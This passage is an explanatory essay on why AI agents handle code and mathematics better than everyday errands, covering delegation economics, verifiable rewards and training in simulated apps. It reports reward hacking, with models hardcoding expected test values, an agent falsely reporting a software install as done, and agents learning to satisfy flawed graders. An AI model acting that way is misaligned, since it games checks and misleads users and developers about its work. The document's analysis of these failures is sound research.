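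Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are all developing AI tools, so their executives have some reason to play down outside agents. But their explanations lead to different predictions. If people don't use agents because most tasks are too short to be worth delegating, they should delegate long and tedious ones, such as claiming a refund for a cancelled flight. If they enjoy planning, they should still delegate checkout. If they lack trust, a guarantee against losses should raise usage even if the agent stays the same. The published figures cover too few kinds of purchase to test these predictions.

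### When delegation is worth it

The value of delegating depends on the time it saves, the cost of an error and the chance of one. Let S be the value of the time saved, L the cost of an error and p the chance that the agent succeeds. Delegation is worthwhile on average if

S > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > 1 − S / L

If an agent saves its user half an hour, worth $15 at $30 an hour, and an error costs $300, then p, the probability that the agent gets the task right, has to exceed 1 − 15/300, or 95%, for the agent to be worth using. An agent that is right nine times in ten would cost its user an average of $30 in errors per task to save $15 of time.

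Now suppose the user checks the booking before the agent pays. The check costs k and catches a share c of the errors:

p > 1 − (S − k) / ((1 − c) × L)

If the check takes five minutes, at a cost of $2.50, and catches nine errors in ten, the average loss from a failed run drops from $300 to $30. The agent then has to succeed only about 58% of the time (1 − 12.50/30). With these figures, the check is worth its cost unless the agent succeeds more than about 99% of the time without it.

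The formula uses the same cost for every error and leaves out privacy and worry. It also assumes that the check never rejects a good booking, that a mistake the user catches costs nothing, and that the user saves the $15 even if the agent fails. But a parent who spots the wrong week may have to do the booking after all. The last column of the table therefore counts the saving only when the agent succeeds.

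| Check before payment | Success needed if time is always saved | Success needed if only success saves time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| $2.50, catches half of errors | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| $2.50, catches nine in ten | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| $2.50, catches 99 in 100 | Any rate | 30.6% |

In the simple version, an agent that always fails would be worth using as long as someone catches nearly all its mistakes, as the bottom row shows. Counting the saving only when the agent succeeds corrects this flaw and raises the 58% to 72%.

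The share of errors that a check catches matters as much as the agent's success rate, and it depends on the kind of error. Parents who spend five minutes with the family calendar should notice that the agent booked the wrong week, but they would have to repeat the search to find out that it overlooked a better hotel. People may also check less carefully after a long run of good bookings, so they could catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve.

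Measured completion rates can't be put directly into the formula either. A failed ShellBench run may have left out a file name, which loses the user a minute rather than $300. If an average failure costs $20 and the user saves the $15 only when the agent succeeds, the agent breaks even at a 57% success rate without any checking. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% would be enough for such errands but far too low for an unchecked flight booking.

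A short errand can require an even higher success rate than the flight. At $30 an hour, the 50 seconds it takes to order an Uber are worth about 42 cents. If telling the agent where to go takes 30 seconds, using the agent saves 17 cents. If a wrong pick-up point costs $10 in delay and fees, the agent would have to be right more than 98.3% of the time to save money on average, and spending ten seconds checking the address would use up half the saving.

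## Why code and mathematics improved first

There are five explanations for why AI seems so much better at code and mathematics than at errands. One is that people judge mistakes in the two areas differently, because a wrong booking costs a family money, while a mathematician loses only the time it takes to reject a wrong proof. Another is that programs can check code and proofs automatically, so models can practise on them. Both fields also offer plenty of written examples, and both consist of text, which may suit a language model better than a screen does. Finally, the people who build the models may have cared more about mathematics than about office tasks such as filling in spreadsheets.

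### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate was therefore

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9.3%

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing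 722 manuscripts*, 2026), but this barely changes the rate.

A travel agent that succeeded 9% of the time would soon have no customers. For open problems it is an extraordinary result, because every solution is a gain and every failed attempt leaves mathematicians where they already were. If p is the chance of success, V the value of a success and L the loss from a failure, then

average value of an attempt = p × V − (1 − p) × L

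In the earlier example of an unchecked flight booking, a success saved $15 worth of time and an error cost $300. At a 9.3% success rate, the agent would cost its user about $271 per attempt on average. On an open problem, the loss from a failure, L, is little more than the cost of computing and checking. Leech and colleagues estimate the computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The formula therefore supports people's habit of crediting a discoverer for its successes but judging an assistant by its failures.

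Announcements of discoveries often leave out the failures. In May, OpenAI reported that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about points in a plane. The company had tried the model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the headline was about this one success. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, gave no number for the problems the model had failed to solve, as the software developer Willison (2026) noticed. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in all, which would make the success rate 2%.

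A good part of the puzzle comes from counting only the successes. GPT-6 Astra completes errands far more often than OpenAI's unreleased model solved open problems. But people who hear only about the solved problems will assume that AI nearly always proves the theorem it is given, and will be baffled when it fails to plan a dinner.

But a gap remains when the same rule applies to both kinds of work. Most adults could probably finish the errands in ShellBench, yet GPT-6 Astra's score would rise from 62.5% to only 75.1% if it got credit for every errand it completed at least once in three attempts. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose research-level problems have known answers but are too hard for most adults to even begin.

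### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar reversal in 1988. Computers could play draughts as well as an adult, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

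Moravec argued that people perceive and move well, without noticing the effort, because these abilities rest on about a billion years of evolution. In his account, abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are still bad at it. The same explanation could apply to errands, since guessing what will upset a tired child may draw on skills much older than algebra.

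In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, disputes both the pattern and the explanation. He says nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either group because neither is interesting.

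Suppose 100 tasks divide equally into four groups: easy for both people and computers, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for computers. In this sample, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for computers. But if researchers discard the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, all 50 remaining tasks fit the paradox.

The contrast between Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a botched dinner plan is open to the same criticism, because it pairs a spectacular success with an embarrassing failure and leaves out less striking results in both areas. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems that mathematicians had also failed to solve, and GPT-6 Astra completed nearly half of ShellBench's errands on all three attempts.

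Moravec's paradox also doesn't predict when a hard task will become easy. Object recognition was a standard example of a hard task until around 2012, when computers improved dramatically at it using ideas largely developed before Moravec's book appeared. Narayanan suggests that the real limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of verifiers, quick and accurate ways to tell good answers from bad ones. Unlike an evolutionary explanation, this one can be used to make predictions about particular tasks.

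### How a check becomes a reward

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a proof checker. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A common version works like this:

1. The developer supplies a problem, such as a function to write, and a program that can test any solution.
2. The model makes several different attempts, say eight.
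3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training software subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each one's own reward.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
6. It repeats the process with many other problems.

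If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passes then each score 0.75 and the failures −0.25, so the model shifts towards what the passes had in common. If all eight fail, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

When a program can check the answers, nobody has to show the model a correct method or read its attempts, so training can run as fast as the computers allow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains, for example, that the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. FrontierMath is a test rather than training material, but the same kind of check can also be used in training.

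In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models had improved faster at software than in other fields partly because code is easy to verify by compiling it and running tests. An earlier training method relied on people to compare pairs of answers, but people are poor judges and tend to prefer longer answers. Automatic checks have flaws too, and Douglas mentioned models that pass a test by writing its expected values straight into the code.

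The first reasoning models support this account. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains came in fields with verifiable answers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI also chose which problems to train on.

### Why satisfaction can't be the reward

Suppose a developer wanted to reward a booking agent whenever the traveller was satisfied. When the agent books the Lisbon trip, the family hasn't left home, so the developer can't measure their satisfaction until weeks or months later, and then only if someone asks them.

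Even then it would be a poor signal. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem, but a family can't take the same holiday eight times. At two trips a year, even eight attempts would take four years. The family's single rating would also reflect all twenty steps of the booking, along with the weather and a cancelled tram. The parents could say whether they enjoyed the hotel, but not whether they would have preferred the one the agent rejected.

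A developer can train the agent on a substitute measure that is available the same day. A program can check the dates, the passport names, the total, the confirmation and the rest of the ten steps that follow rules. Training on these checks alone could produce an agent that makes no booking errors but chooses holidays that travellers don't want. The developer could instead ask a person or another model to rate the itinerary, but the agent would then learn what makes an itinerary look good, perhaps attractive photographs and a long list of outings.

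Some everyday errands also have outcomes that a program can verify. It can check whether a refund has reached the account, or whether a cancelled subscription has stopped charging the card. If verifiable rewards explain why code and mathematics improved first, agents should improve at these errands sooner than at choosing a hotel.

### Written examples and screens

A model that fails every attempt gets no useful reward, so it needs some ability before reinforcement learning can start. That ability comes from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Douglas told Patel that game-playing systems from around 2017 failed for a long time before they earned any reward, whereas language models can already do some of the tasks.

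Programmers and mathematicians have published a great deal of material suitable for training AI models. A public software project often includes the code, its tests and a record of each correction, and a mathematics paper sets out its argument step by step. A family that books a holiday has a confirmation email, but seldom writes down which other hotels it considered or why it rejected them.

Plentiful written examples may get a model started, but they don't replace a good signal about which attempts are better. Novels and essays are among the most plentiful texts, yet Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. Altman said most of the effort had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering.

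The case that text interfaces helped coding agents improve first is similarly mixed. A coding agent reads and writes text, while a booking agent often has to interpret a page designed for people. On WorldTravel, GPT-5.2 did much better with text than with screenshots. But agents on ShellBench worked through a command line and still failed more than a third of the time, so screens can't be the main problem there.

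Models have also improved quickly at some highly visual tasks. One test OpenAI reported in September measures how accurately a model transcribes printed string quartets into digital notation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Hardly anyone judges intelligence by this skill, but a program can grade it by counting the differences between the model's transcription and the correct one. Douglas argued in 2025 that computer use was not fundamentally different from software engineering, only slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop.

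### What laboratories chose to work on

Douglas also told Patel that models improved at mathematics and competitive programming first because researchers at AI labs see these skills as prestigious. Researchers, he said, "love working on the bars of intelligence that they themselves resonate with". He said they respect a model that beats them at AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but don't much care whether it beats them at building a spreadsheet.

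He also argued, more practically, that coding was immensely valuable and more tractable, and that the labs had too few people to work on everything. When Patel asked about an agent that could search a user's email to prepare a tax return, Douglas replied that one person-month of work would solve it. Altman's comment that OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" for GPT-5.2 also suggests that labs had to choose what to work on. Neither remark shows whether prestige or commercial demand led labs to put coding first, since a short-staffed lab would prioritize programmers' needs even if its researchers preferred working on spreadsheets.

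Spending is the best evidence that neglect does not explain today's failures. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each to train ChatGPT Agent. At that price, the total would be at least $4 million. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at labs and their suppliers and found that mathematics and coding came first, but that office workflows had become a major area of growth. It also cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, though that sum would cover code as well as office work. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising Astra's ability to fill in forms and organise calendars.

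Prestige may still explain why this work started late, but two predictions that Douglas made in the same interview suggest that it does not fully explain the lag. He expected agents to do close to a day's work for a junior software engineer within about a year, and he agreed that flight booking would be "totally solved" by May 2026. The software prediction held up well, since METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. On ClawBench's travel tasks, which include live websites that block agents, the best model in April 2026 succeeded 30.8% of the time. Douglas knew the labs' priorities and still underestimated how hard it would be for agents to book travel.

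### Checkability against prestige

Mathematics is both prestigious and easy to check, so its progress alone can't show which factor matters more. The table compares it with tasks that have only one of these qualities, or neither, using the change in scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's September results. The prestige labels are a judgement about what AI researchers admire.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
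|---|---|---|
| High prestige | Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4): 83.0% to 97.6% | Medical questions from professional practice (HealthBench Professional): 60.5% to 63.4% |
| Low prestige | Finding the right control on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro): 76.9% to 92.7% | Design work (OpenAI's internal tasks): 47.4% to 50.0% |

Astra closed 86% of the remaining distance to 100% in mathematics and 68% in finding controls, but only 7% on the medical questions and 5% in design. Higher prestige makes a modest difference within each column, but easier checking makes a large one, so checkability is clearly the better predictor of improvement in this small sample.

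Other results from the same announcement fit this explanation less well. On DeepSWE, a coding test, the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, although code is prestigious and easy to check. On AutomationBench, which tests unglamorous office workflows, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but still failed most of the tasks. Automatic checking seems to make fast progress possible without guaranteeing it, and performance can improve quickly from a very low level.

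Progress in the right-hand column is also harder to measure, because improvement is hard to detect when a task is hard to check. HealthBench Professional uses a language model as the grader and adjusts for length, and a grader that misses subtle improvements would make progress look slower than it was. However, a more direct test of unglamorous work suggests a real shortfall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

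The slow progress in that column also suggests that mathematical skill does not transfer freely to other work. If it did, a model that had solved almost all of FrontierMath should have improved by more than three points on medical questions. Marcus (2026) went further in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, warning that the October results might reflect clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a verifiable field, "with no generality whatsoever". That is probably too strong, because OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose one that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

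Tasks can become easier to check. Mathematics became much easier to check between February and October 2026, while its prestige stayed the same. In February, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that required full written arguments. It judged that at least five of its proofs were probably correct and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, its model was translating its own proofs into Lean, and by Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate.

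Naam's point that benchmarks favour work a program can check applies within mathematics too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, which leaves out much of mathematics. A benchmark of errands chosen by the same rule could test whether an agent got the passport names and train times right. It couldn't test the choice between a small central room and a larger one further out unless somebody first wrote down what the family wanted.

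## Whether specialised training data closes the gap

If errands seldom come with automatic checks, developers can build the checks themselves. They can record people booking flights, copy booking sites and let agents practise on the copies. Behind this work is a claim about why agents fail: few recorded examples of everyday tasks exist, so collecting or simulating enough of them will fix the failures. The claim has four premises:

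1. Practice material for everyday tasks is scarce.
2. The scarcity causes failures, so a model that practises more will fail less.
3. What a model learns in practice carries over to new apps, live services and repeated runs.
4. Enough practice would remove the failures that remain.

### Kinds of training data

| Kind of data | What it contains | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Screens and actions from people who completed a task | Mistakes, and how people recover from them |
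| Copied websites and apps | A working imitation that resets after each attempt | Fraud checks, other customers and real money |
| Generated tasks | A request, starting data and a grader, all written by a model | Needs the model didn't think of |
| Simulated users | Conversations with a model that plays the customer | Impatience, and preferences that form along the way |
| Logs of real use | What people asked an agent to do, and what it did | Errands that people don't yet give to agents |

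Developers often combine recordings of people with simulated apps. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in phone apps and used language models to rebuild 50 of the apps as working copies. The first build took an estimated 3.6 hours and 1,160 model calls per app.

Generated tasks are cheaper still. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, describe a system that turns a plain request, such as "generate 10 email management tasks", into practice environments. One module works out what the tasks must involve. Another writes the instructions, the tools, the starting data and the scoring rules. A third rejects any task that is malformed, omits part of the request or looks impossible. The system produced 1,040 environments for about $80. It scores each run as

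score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is scored as 1 or 0, so a single forbidden action cancels the rest of the score. Robustness is the share of deliberate faults from which the agent recovers. The system makes a quarter of the tool calls fail at random. All the models that Li and colleagues tested recovered from every fault, but the best completion score was only 56.7%. Practice with faults like these would probably teach agents little about recovery, because a failed call is easy to notice, unlike a wrong travel date.

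Li and colleagues also propose using the system to produce training tasks, but their experiments evaluate existing agents and don't train any. They show that practice material is now easy to produce. This weakens the premise that such material is scarce, though not for records of why people choose one hotel over another.

### One round of practice on a copied booking site

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, built 28 imitation phone apps and stored everything about them, from messages to account balances, as structured text that a program can read, change and restore. A booking site built in the same way could train an agent as follows:

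1. The software loads a starting state, with flights, prices and the family's saved details, and gives the model a request: "Book Manchester to Lisbon, 12 to 16 April, two adults and a five-year-old, under £600."
2. It makes eight identical copies of the site. The model attempts the task once in each, seeing only the screen.
3. After each attempt, a program compares the site's data with the starting state. It looks for the right order, and for any change that nobody requested.
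4. The program gives a reward for the parts completed. It reduces the reward if the agent changed something else or wrongly reported success.
5. As in training on code, the software compares each reward with the average of the eight and updates the model to favour the better attempts.
6. The site resets and another task begins. From time to time, the developers test the updated model on tasks they kept out of training.

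Suppose two of eight attempts book the trip correctly and earn a reward of 1. Five choose the right flight but enter a wrong birth date, and earn 0.5 each. The last one books correctly but also buys insurance, so the program halves its reward to 0.5. The average is 0.625. The two clean bookings are 0.375 above it and the booking with insurance is 0.125 below, so the update discourages the unwanted purchase even though the family would have got their flights.

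Nobody could do this on the airline's real site, where eight attempts might place eight orders. Each MobileGym copy needs about 400 megabytes of memory and starts in three seconds, so one server can run hundreds. Full virtual computers need more resources, and Wu and colleagues note that the team behind UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates screens, used thousands of them to train it.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. A model learns only when its attempts at a task earn different rewards, so Wang and colleagues generated new tasks that their model sometimes completed and sometimes failed. After an initial stage of training, the model scored 48.7% on their benchmark. Twenty more rounds on the original kind of task raised the score to 52.2%. Using new tasks for those rounds instead raised it to 56.9% when the tasks were generated without regard to the model's level, and to 61.1%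 when they were matched to it.

The same requirement makes the hardest tasks difficult to train on. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts at about a quarter of ShellBench's tasks. If it also failed all eight attempts at one of these tasks in training, the software could identify the closest attempt only by using partial credit.

### Scores before and after training

The table compares small models before and after they practised in simulated apps. Each row tests the same model twice.

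| Study | Model size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 256 tasks in simulated phone apps | 9.4% | 22.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 billion | 1,044 tasks in rebuilt apps | 40.9% | 61.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 billion | The 176 of these in apps absent from training | 39.2% | 52.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 billion | AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark by another team | 57.8% | 63.2% |
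| Wang and colleagues | 9 billion | MobileWorld, a phone benchmark partly by the same researchers | 18.5% | 27.4% |

Lack of practice therefore caused some of the failures, at least in models of this size. The model also improved on apps and tests it had never practised on, though by less than on the full benchmark.

Training helped least with the hardest tasks. Wu and colleagues sorted their tasks into four levels of difficulty, based on how well eight other models had done on them. Training raised the success rate from 71.2% to 92.5% at the easiest level, from 12.3% to 37.7% at the second, from 0.6% to 11.7% at the third, and from 0.3% to 1.2% at the hardest. The training was short, with ten updates on 160 kinds of task, so a longer run might have achieved more.

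Some of the improvement was in error recovery. On a real phone, the untrained model tried to post in a Reddit community that requires a label on every post. The post button stayed grey, and the model kept pressing it until it ran out of steps. The trained model added the missing label and posted. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) describes similar changes in a model that practised on generated websites and then worked on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Before training, it searched for Spotify in the software store and reported the task as done without clicking "Install". It also gave up looking for Arabic in a list of languages after five steps, while the trained model kept looking and found it. The researchers picked these examples from tasks the model failed on every run before training and passed on every run afterwards, so the examples illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

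### Amazon's Nova Act

Amazon sells an agent, Nova Act, trained in this way. According to Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*, it learns by trial and error in "gyms" that replicate travel sites, customer databases and project management tools. Amazon argues that agents need reinforcement learning across many useful environments, not just fine-tuning on simple demonstrations.

Amazon has reported success rates above 90% for both single interactions and whole tasks. In its internal tests of the first version, the figure covered single interactions such as picking a date or dismissing a pop-up, The Decoder reported. At 90% per interaction, an agent that couldn't recover from errors would complete ten in a row only 35% of the time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a figure of over 90% for whole tasks with the later commercial service.

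The tasks behind the later figure are narrower than a family's request for a holiday. AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025) describes repetitive workflows that a developer defines in advance, with a human supervisor to take over when necessary. Amazon encourages developers to split the work into small commands and add instructions such as "don't accept the insurance upsell". In the Lisbon trip, that instruction would settle half of step 16 before the agent started. A single success rate for the whole product can't show how much of its reliability came from the gyms and how much from developers making choices in advance.

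### Training and structure in travel planning

Two studies of travel planning help separate the effect of training from that of the structure around the model. In *RETAIL*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,182 planning conversations about trips to Chinese cities, using GPT-4o to help simulate the tourists, and used 6,000 of the conversations for training. In their planning system, one agent extracts the traveller's requirements, a second outlines the trip and a third fills in the details. The table shows the share of plans that passed every check.

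| Model | On its own | In the three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81% | 1.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 1.40% | 2.72% |

Further training on the recorded conversations (fine-tuning) raised the small model's pass rate by 1.4 percentage points, and the three-agent system added another 1.3. The model had never produced a passing plan before. With both changes it outperformed the much larger GPT-4o, but about 97 in 100 of its plans still failed.

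Fine-tuning on the data improved the small model's ability to meet travellers' preferences far more than its ability to produce workable plans. The share of its plans that met all the traveller's preferences, such as hotel type and places to visit, rose from 22.9% to 56.6%. The share that met all the commonsense rules, such as that every place must exist and activities must be at least 30 minutes apart, rose only from 0% to 1.6%.

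Strict grading makes the result look worse than it would to a traveller. The pass rate was 2.72%, but five annotators judged that a typical plan needed only 1.2 edits to be usable if the system had asked clarifying questions first, and 2.1 if it hadn't. The annotators weren't independent, since they had helped to build the dataset. No plan passed unless the system had asked clarifying questions.

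*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) compared two planners on TravelPlanner that used the same model, tools and 45 training requests. One planned the trip a day at a time. In the other, a coordinator divided the trip into days, and copies of the model planned the days in parallel. A conventional program kept a shared record of spending and bookings and rejected any choice that broke the total budget or used the same restaurant twice.

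The sequential planner passed 43.98% of the test requests and the structured one 52.65%, so the structure added 8.7 points. It also made the outcome of training more predictable. Across four training runs with different random seeds, the sequential planner's score ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, while the structured planner's scores had a standard deviation of only half a point.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping track of shared limits. On five-day trips, the sequential planner was within budget 98% of the time on day one but only 42% by day five. With the structure, the figures were 99% and 91%. When Bui and colleagues removed the program that enforced the limits, the pass rate on their validation requests fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on which of their tables is used. Removing the coordinator lowered it by 13 to 14 points.

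The main comparison doesn't include an untrained version of the model, so the effect of training is less certain. In tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model without this training, scored below 15% on TravelPlanner, so training may well have added 30 points or more to the sequential planner. The small model those researchers trained scored 62.8%, higher than HiMAP-Travel. But every request in TravelPlanner follows the same rules and draws on the same database. A model can learn from 45 examples never to repeat a restaurant, which would help on all 1,000 test requests but wouldn't make it better at planning trips under other rules.

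### From copies to real phones

An agent trained on a copy of an app can learn something false about the real one. In the delivery app Meituan, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation page and leaves the setting unchanged until the user confirms. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the app with an approach modelled on an earlier system, the same tap switched quick pay off immediately. A grader that checked only the final setting passed the run. An agent that practised there would be rewarded for one tap, then leave quick pay on in the real app.

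The researchers measured how much such errors matter by training the same model separately on two sets of copies. They checked one set by replaying each recorded task and comparing the results with the original recordings. They checked the other only with tests based on the builder's own understanding of the app. Each trained model then attempted the same 100 tasks in simulation and on real phones.

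| How the researchers checked the copies | Gain in simulation | Gain on real phones | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against recordings of the real app | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94% |
| Against the builder's own understanding | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 55% |

A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have chosen the worse copies.

Wu and colleagues report that 95.1% of their gain survived on a real phone, but that figure comes from 59 tasks, most of which the model could complete at least sometimes in simulation. Training raised its success rate on these from 19 tasks (32.2%) to 43 (72.9%). The researchers also tried 15 of the 189 tasks on which the model had nearly always failed in simulation, and it failed all 15 before and after training. Spread over the full set of 256 tasks, the 24 extra successes are a gain of about nine percentage points.

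Neither study's phone tests included irreversible actions, the hardest part of buying a ticket. All of Wang and colleagues' phone tasks also came from apps the model had practised on, so their experiment doesn't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar live app. Wu and colleagues say their copies leave out fraud checks, slow responses and changes on the company's servers, among other omissions. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) similarly warns that simulations only approximate systems such as payment processing, so an agent may struggle on a live service that looks identical to the simulation.

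There is some evidence that training makes success more dependable. Wu and colleagues ran each of their 256 tasks four times in simulation, before and after training. On 26 tasks, the model went from at most one success in four runs to at least three, and no task moved the other way. But on 189 tasks, nearly three-quarters of the total, it succeeded at most once in four runs both before and after training.

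### Learning to satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at earning rewards, which helps users only to the extent that the grader rewards what they want. Language models are risky graders because they make mistakes. When Wu and colleagues reviewed 118 runs on the real phone by hand, they found that an AI judge had misjudged 12 of them. A second AI judge also made 12 errors, not all on the same runs. Training can magnify such mistakes because it makes any behaviour that wrongly earns a reward more common.

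Checking recorded actions is safer than trusting an agent's report. Li and colleagues take the record of tool calls from the server, so an agent earns no credit for an email it only claims to have sent. They also limit the AI judge to 55% of the score, aiming to keep most of each score deterministic, but that limit still means the judge can decide more than half of it.

An accurate program can also enforce a poor rule. An agent that practised on TREK's lists would learn to offer baby cots to any family with children. In the practice round above, the penalty for buying insurance is right for most families, but not for one that wanted insurance and forgot to mention it.

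The simulation shapes habits as well. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), one agent practised with a live search engine and another with a simulated one that deliberately left details out of its summaries. The second agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4 per task, while the first dropped to 1.5. The extra reading helped, and the second agent scored slightly higher, at 50.3% compared with 45.6%. But simulation could also teach bad habits. If prices never change on a copied booking site, an agent may not learn to recheck them at checkout.

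Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks may also discourage it from asking the user first. Wu and colleagues tested models on seven payment tasks and seven other risky tasks, such as closing an account. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64.3% of the payments and 71.4% of the others, and the researchers found no sign that any model refused. The instructions called for these actions, so finishing was usually correct. To learn when to stop, an agent would need practice tasks in which the fare rises from £600 to £900 and the only rewarded action is to ask the parents.

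### Three arguments against special data

Some people expect general improvements in AI models to make this kind of practice unnecessary. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.9% and Qwen3.7-Plus 70.6%, compared with 61.1% for the specially trained small model. On apps it had not been trained on, the small model scored 16 points lower than Qwen3.7-Plus. A developer who can afford a large model would therefore do better to use it than to train a small one on these copies.

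But the larger models had probably practised on something similar. OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to train ChatGPT Agent, so a general model's progress on errands may come partly from specialised data. Small specialised models can also score close to larger general ones on some tests. UI-Venus-2, a 9-billion-parameter model built for operating screens, scored 80.2% on AndroidWorld, compared with 81.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus. To settle the question, someone would have to train a leading model with and without this data. Comparing results from different papers can't settle it because the test conditions vary too much. For example, Wu and colleagues report a score of 58.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MobileGym's tasks, while Wang and colleagues report 31.3%.

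Others argue that agents shouldn't need to learn screens at all. A direct connection to the airline replaces the date picker, and a constraint solver, a kind of planning algorithm, replaces much of the planning. The language model only has to translate the request into a form such as this:

minimise flights + hotel + transfers

subject to: flights + hotel + transfers + food + tickets ≤ £1,500

subject to: landing time + 1 hour ≤ departure of the last train

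The solver then returns the cheapest trip that satisfies both conditions, or establishes that none exists. Deng and colleagues cite two planners from 2024, TRIP-PAL and To the Globe, that combine language models with this kind of guarantee. Another such system reached 97% on TravelPlanner, and training has not brought any language model close to that figure without a solver. HiMAP-Travel's spending record applies the same idea on a smaller scale, because a program tracks and enforces the budget instead of the model.

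Better software around a model, known as a harness, can also compete with training. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in different harnesses, its score rose from 53.3% in the simplest to 69.0% in the best. However, the model avoided forbidden actions less often in the best harness, in 87.5% of tasks compared with 95.4% in the simplest.

Solvers work best when the rules are complete. If the model leaves out the child's carsickness, the solver may follow its rules correctly and still return a trip with a two-hour coach ride because it is the cheapest. Deng and colleagues make a similar criticism of traditional travel planners, which schedule well but don't help people work out what they want. Many sellers also offer no direct connection, so screen skills remain useful for the sites that permit agents but weren't built for them.

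Other people's recorded holidays can't show an agent that this family's child gets sick on coaches. But they can show that families with young children often have such problems, and practice conversations can teach the agent to ask about them. Practice can also teach it to use the answer, which agents on VitaBench 2.0 often failed to do. RETAIL's small model improved most at meeting preferences that the tourist had stated.

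How well an agent can learn to ask questions will depend on the users it practises with, and so far these are mostly simulated. Seshadri and colleagues call simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones in a 2026 study cited in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Simulated users with fixed preferences can't teach an agent to cope with users who change their minds.

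### Which failures practice has reduced

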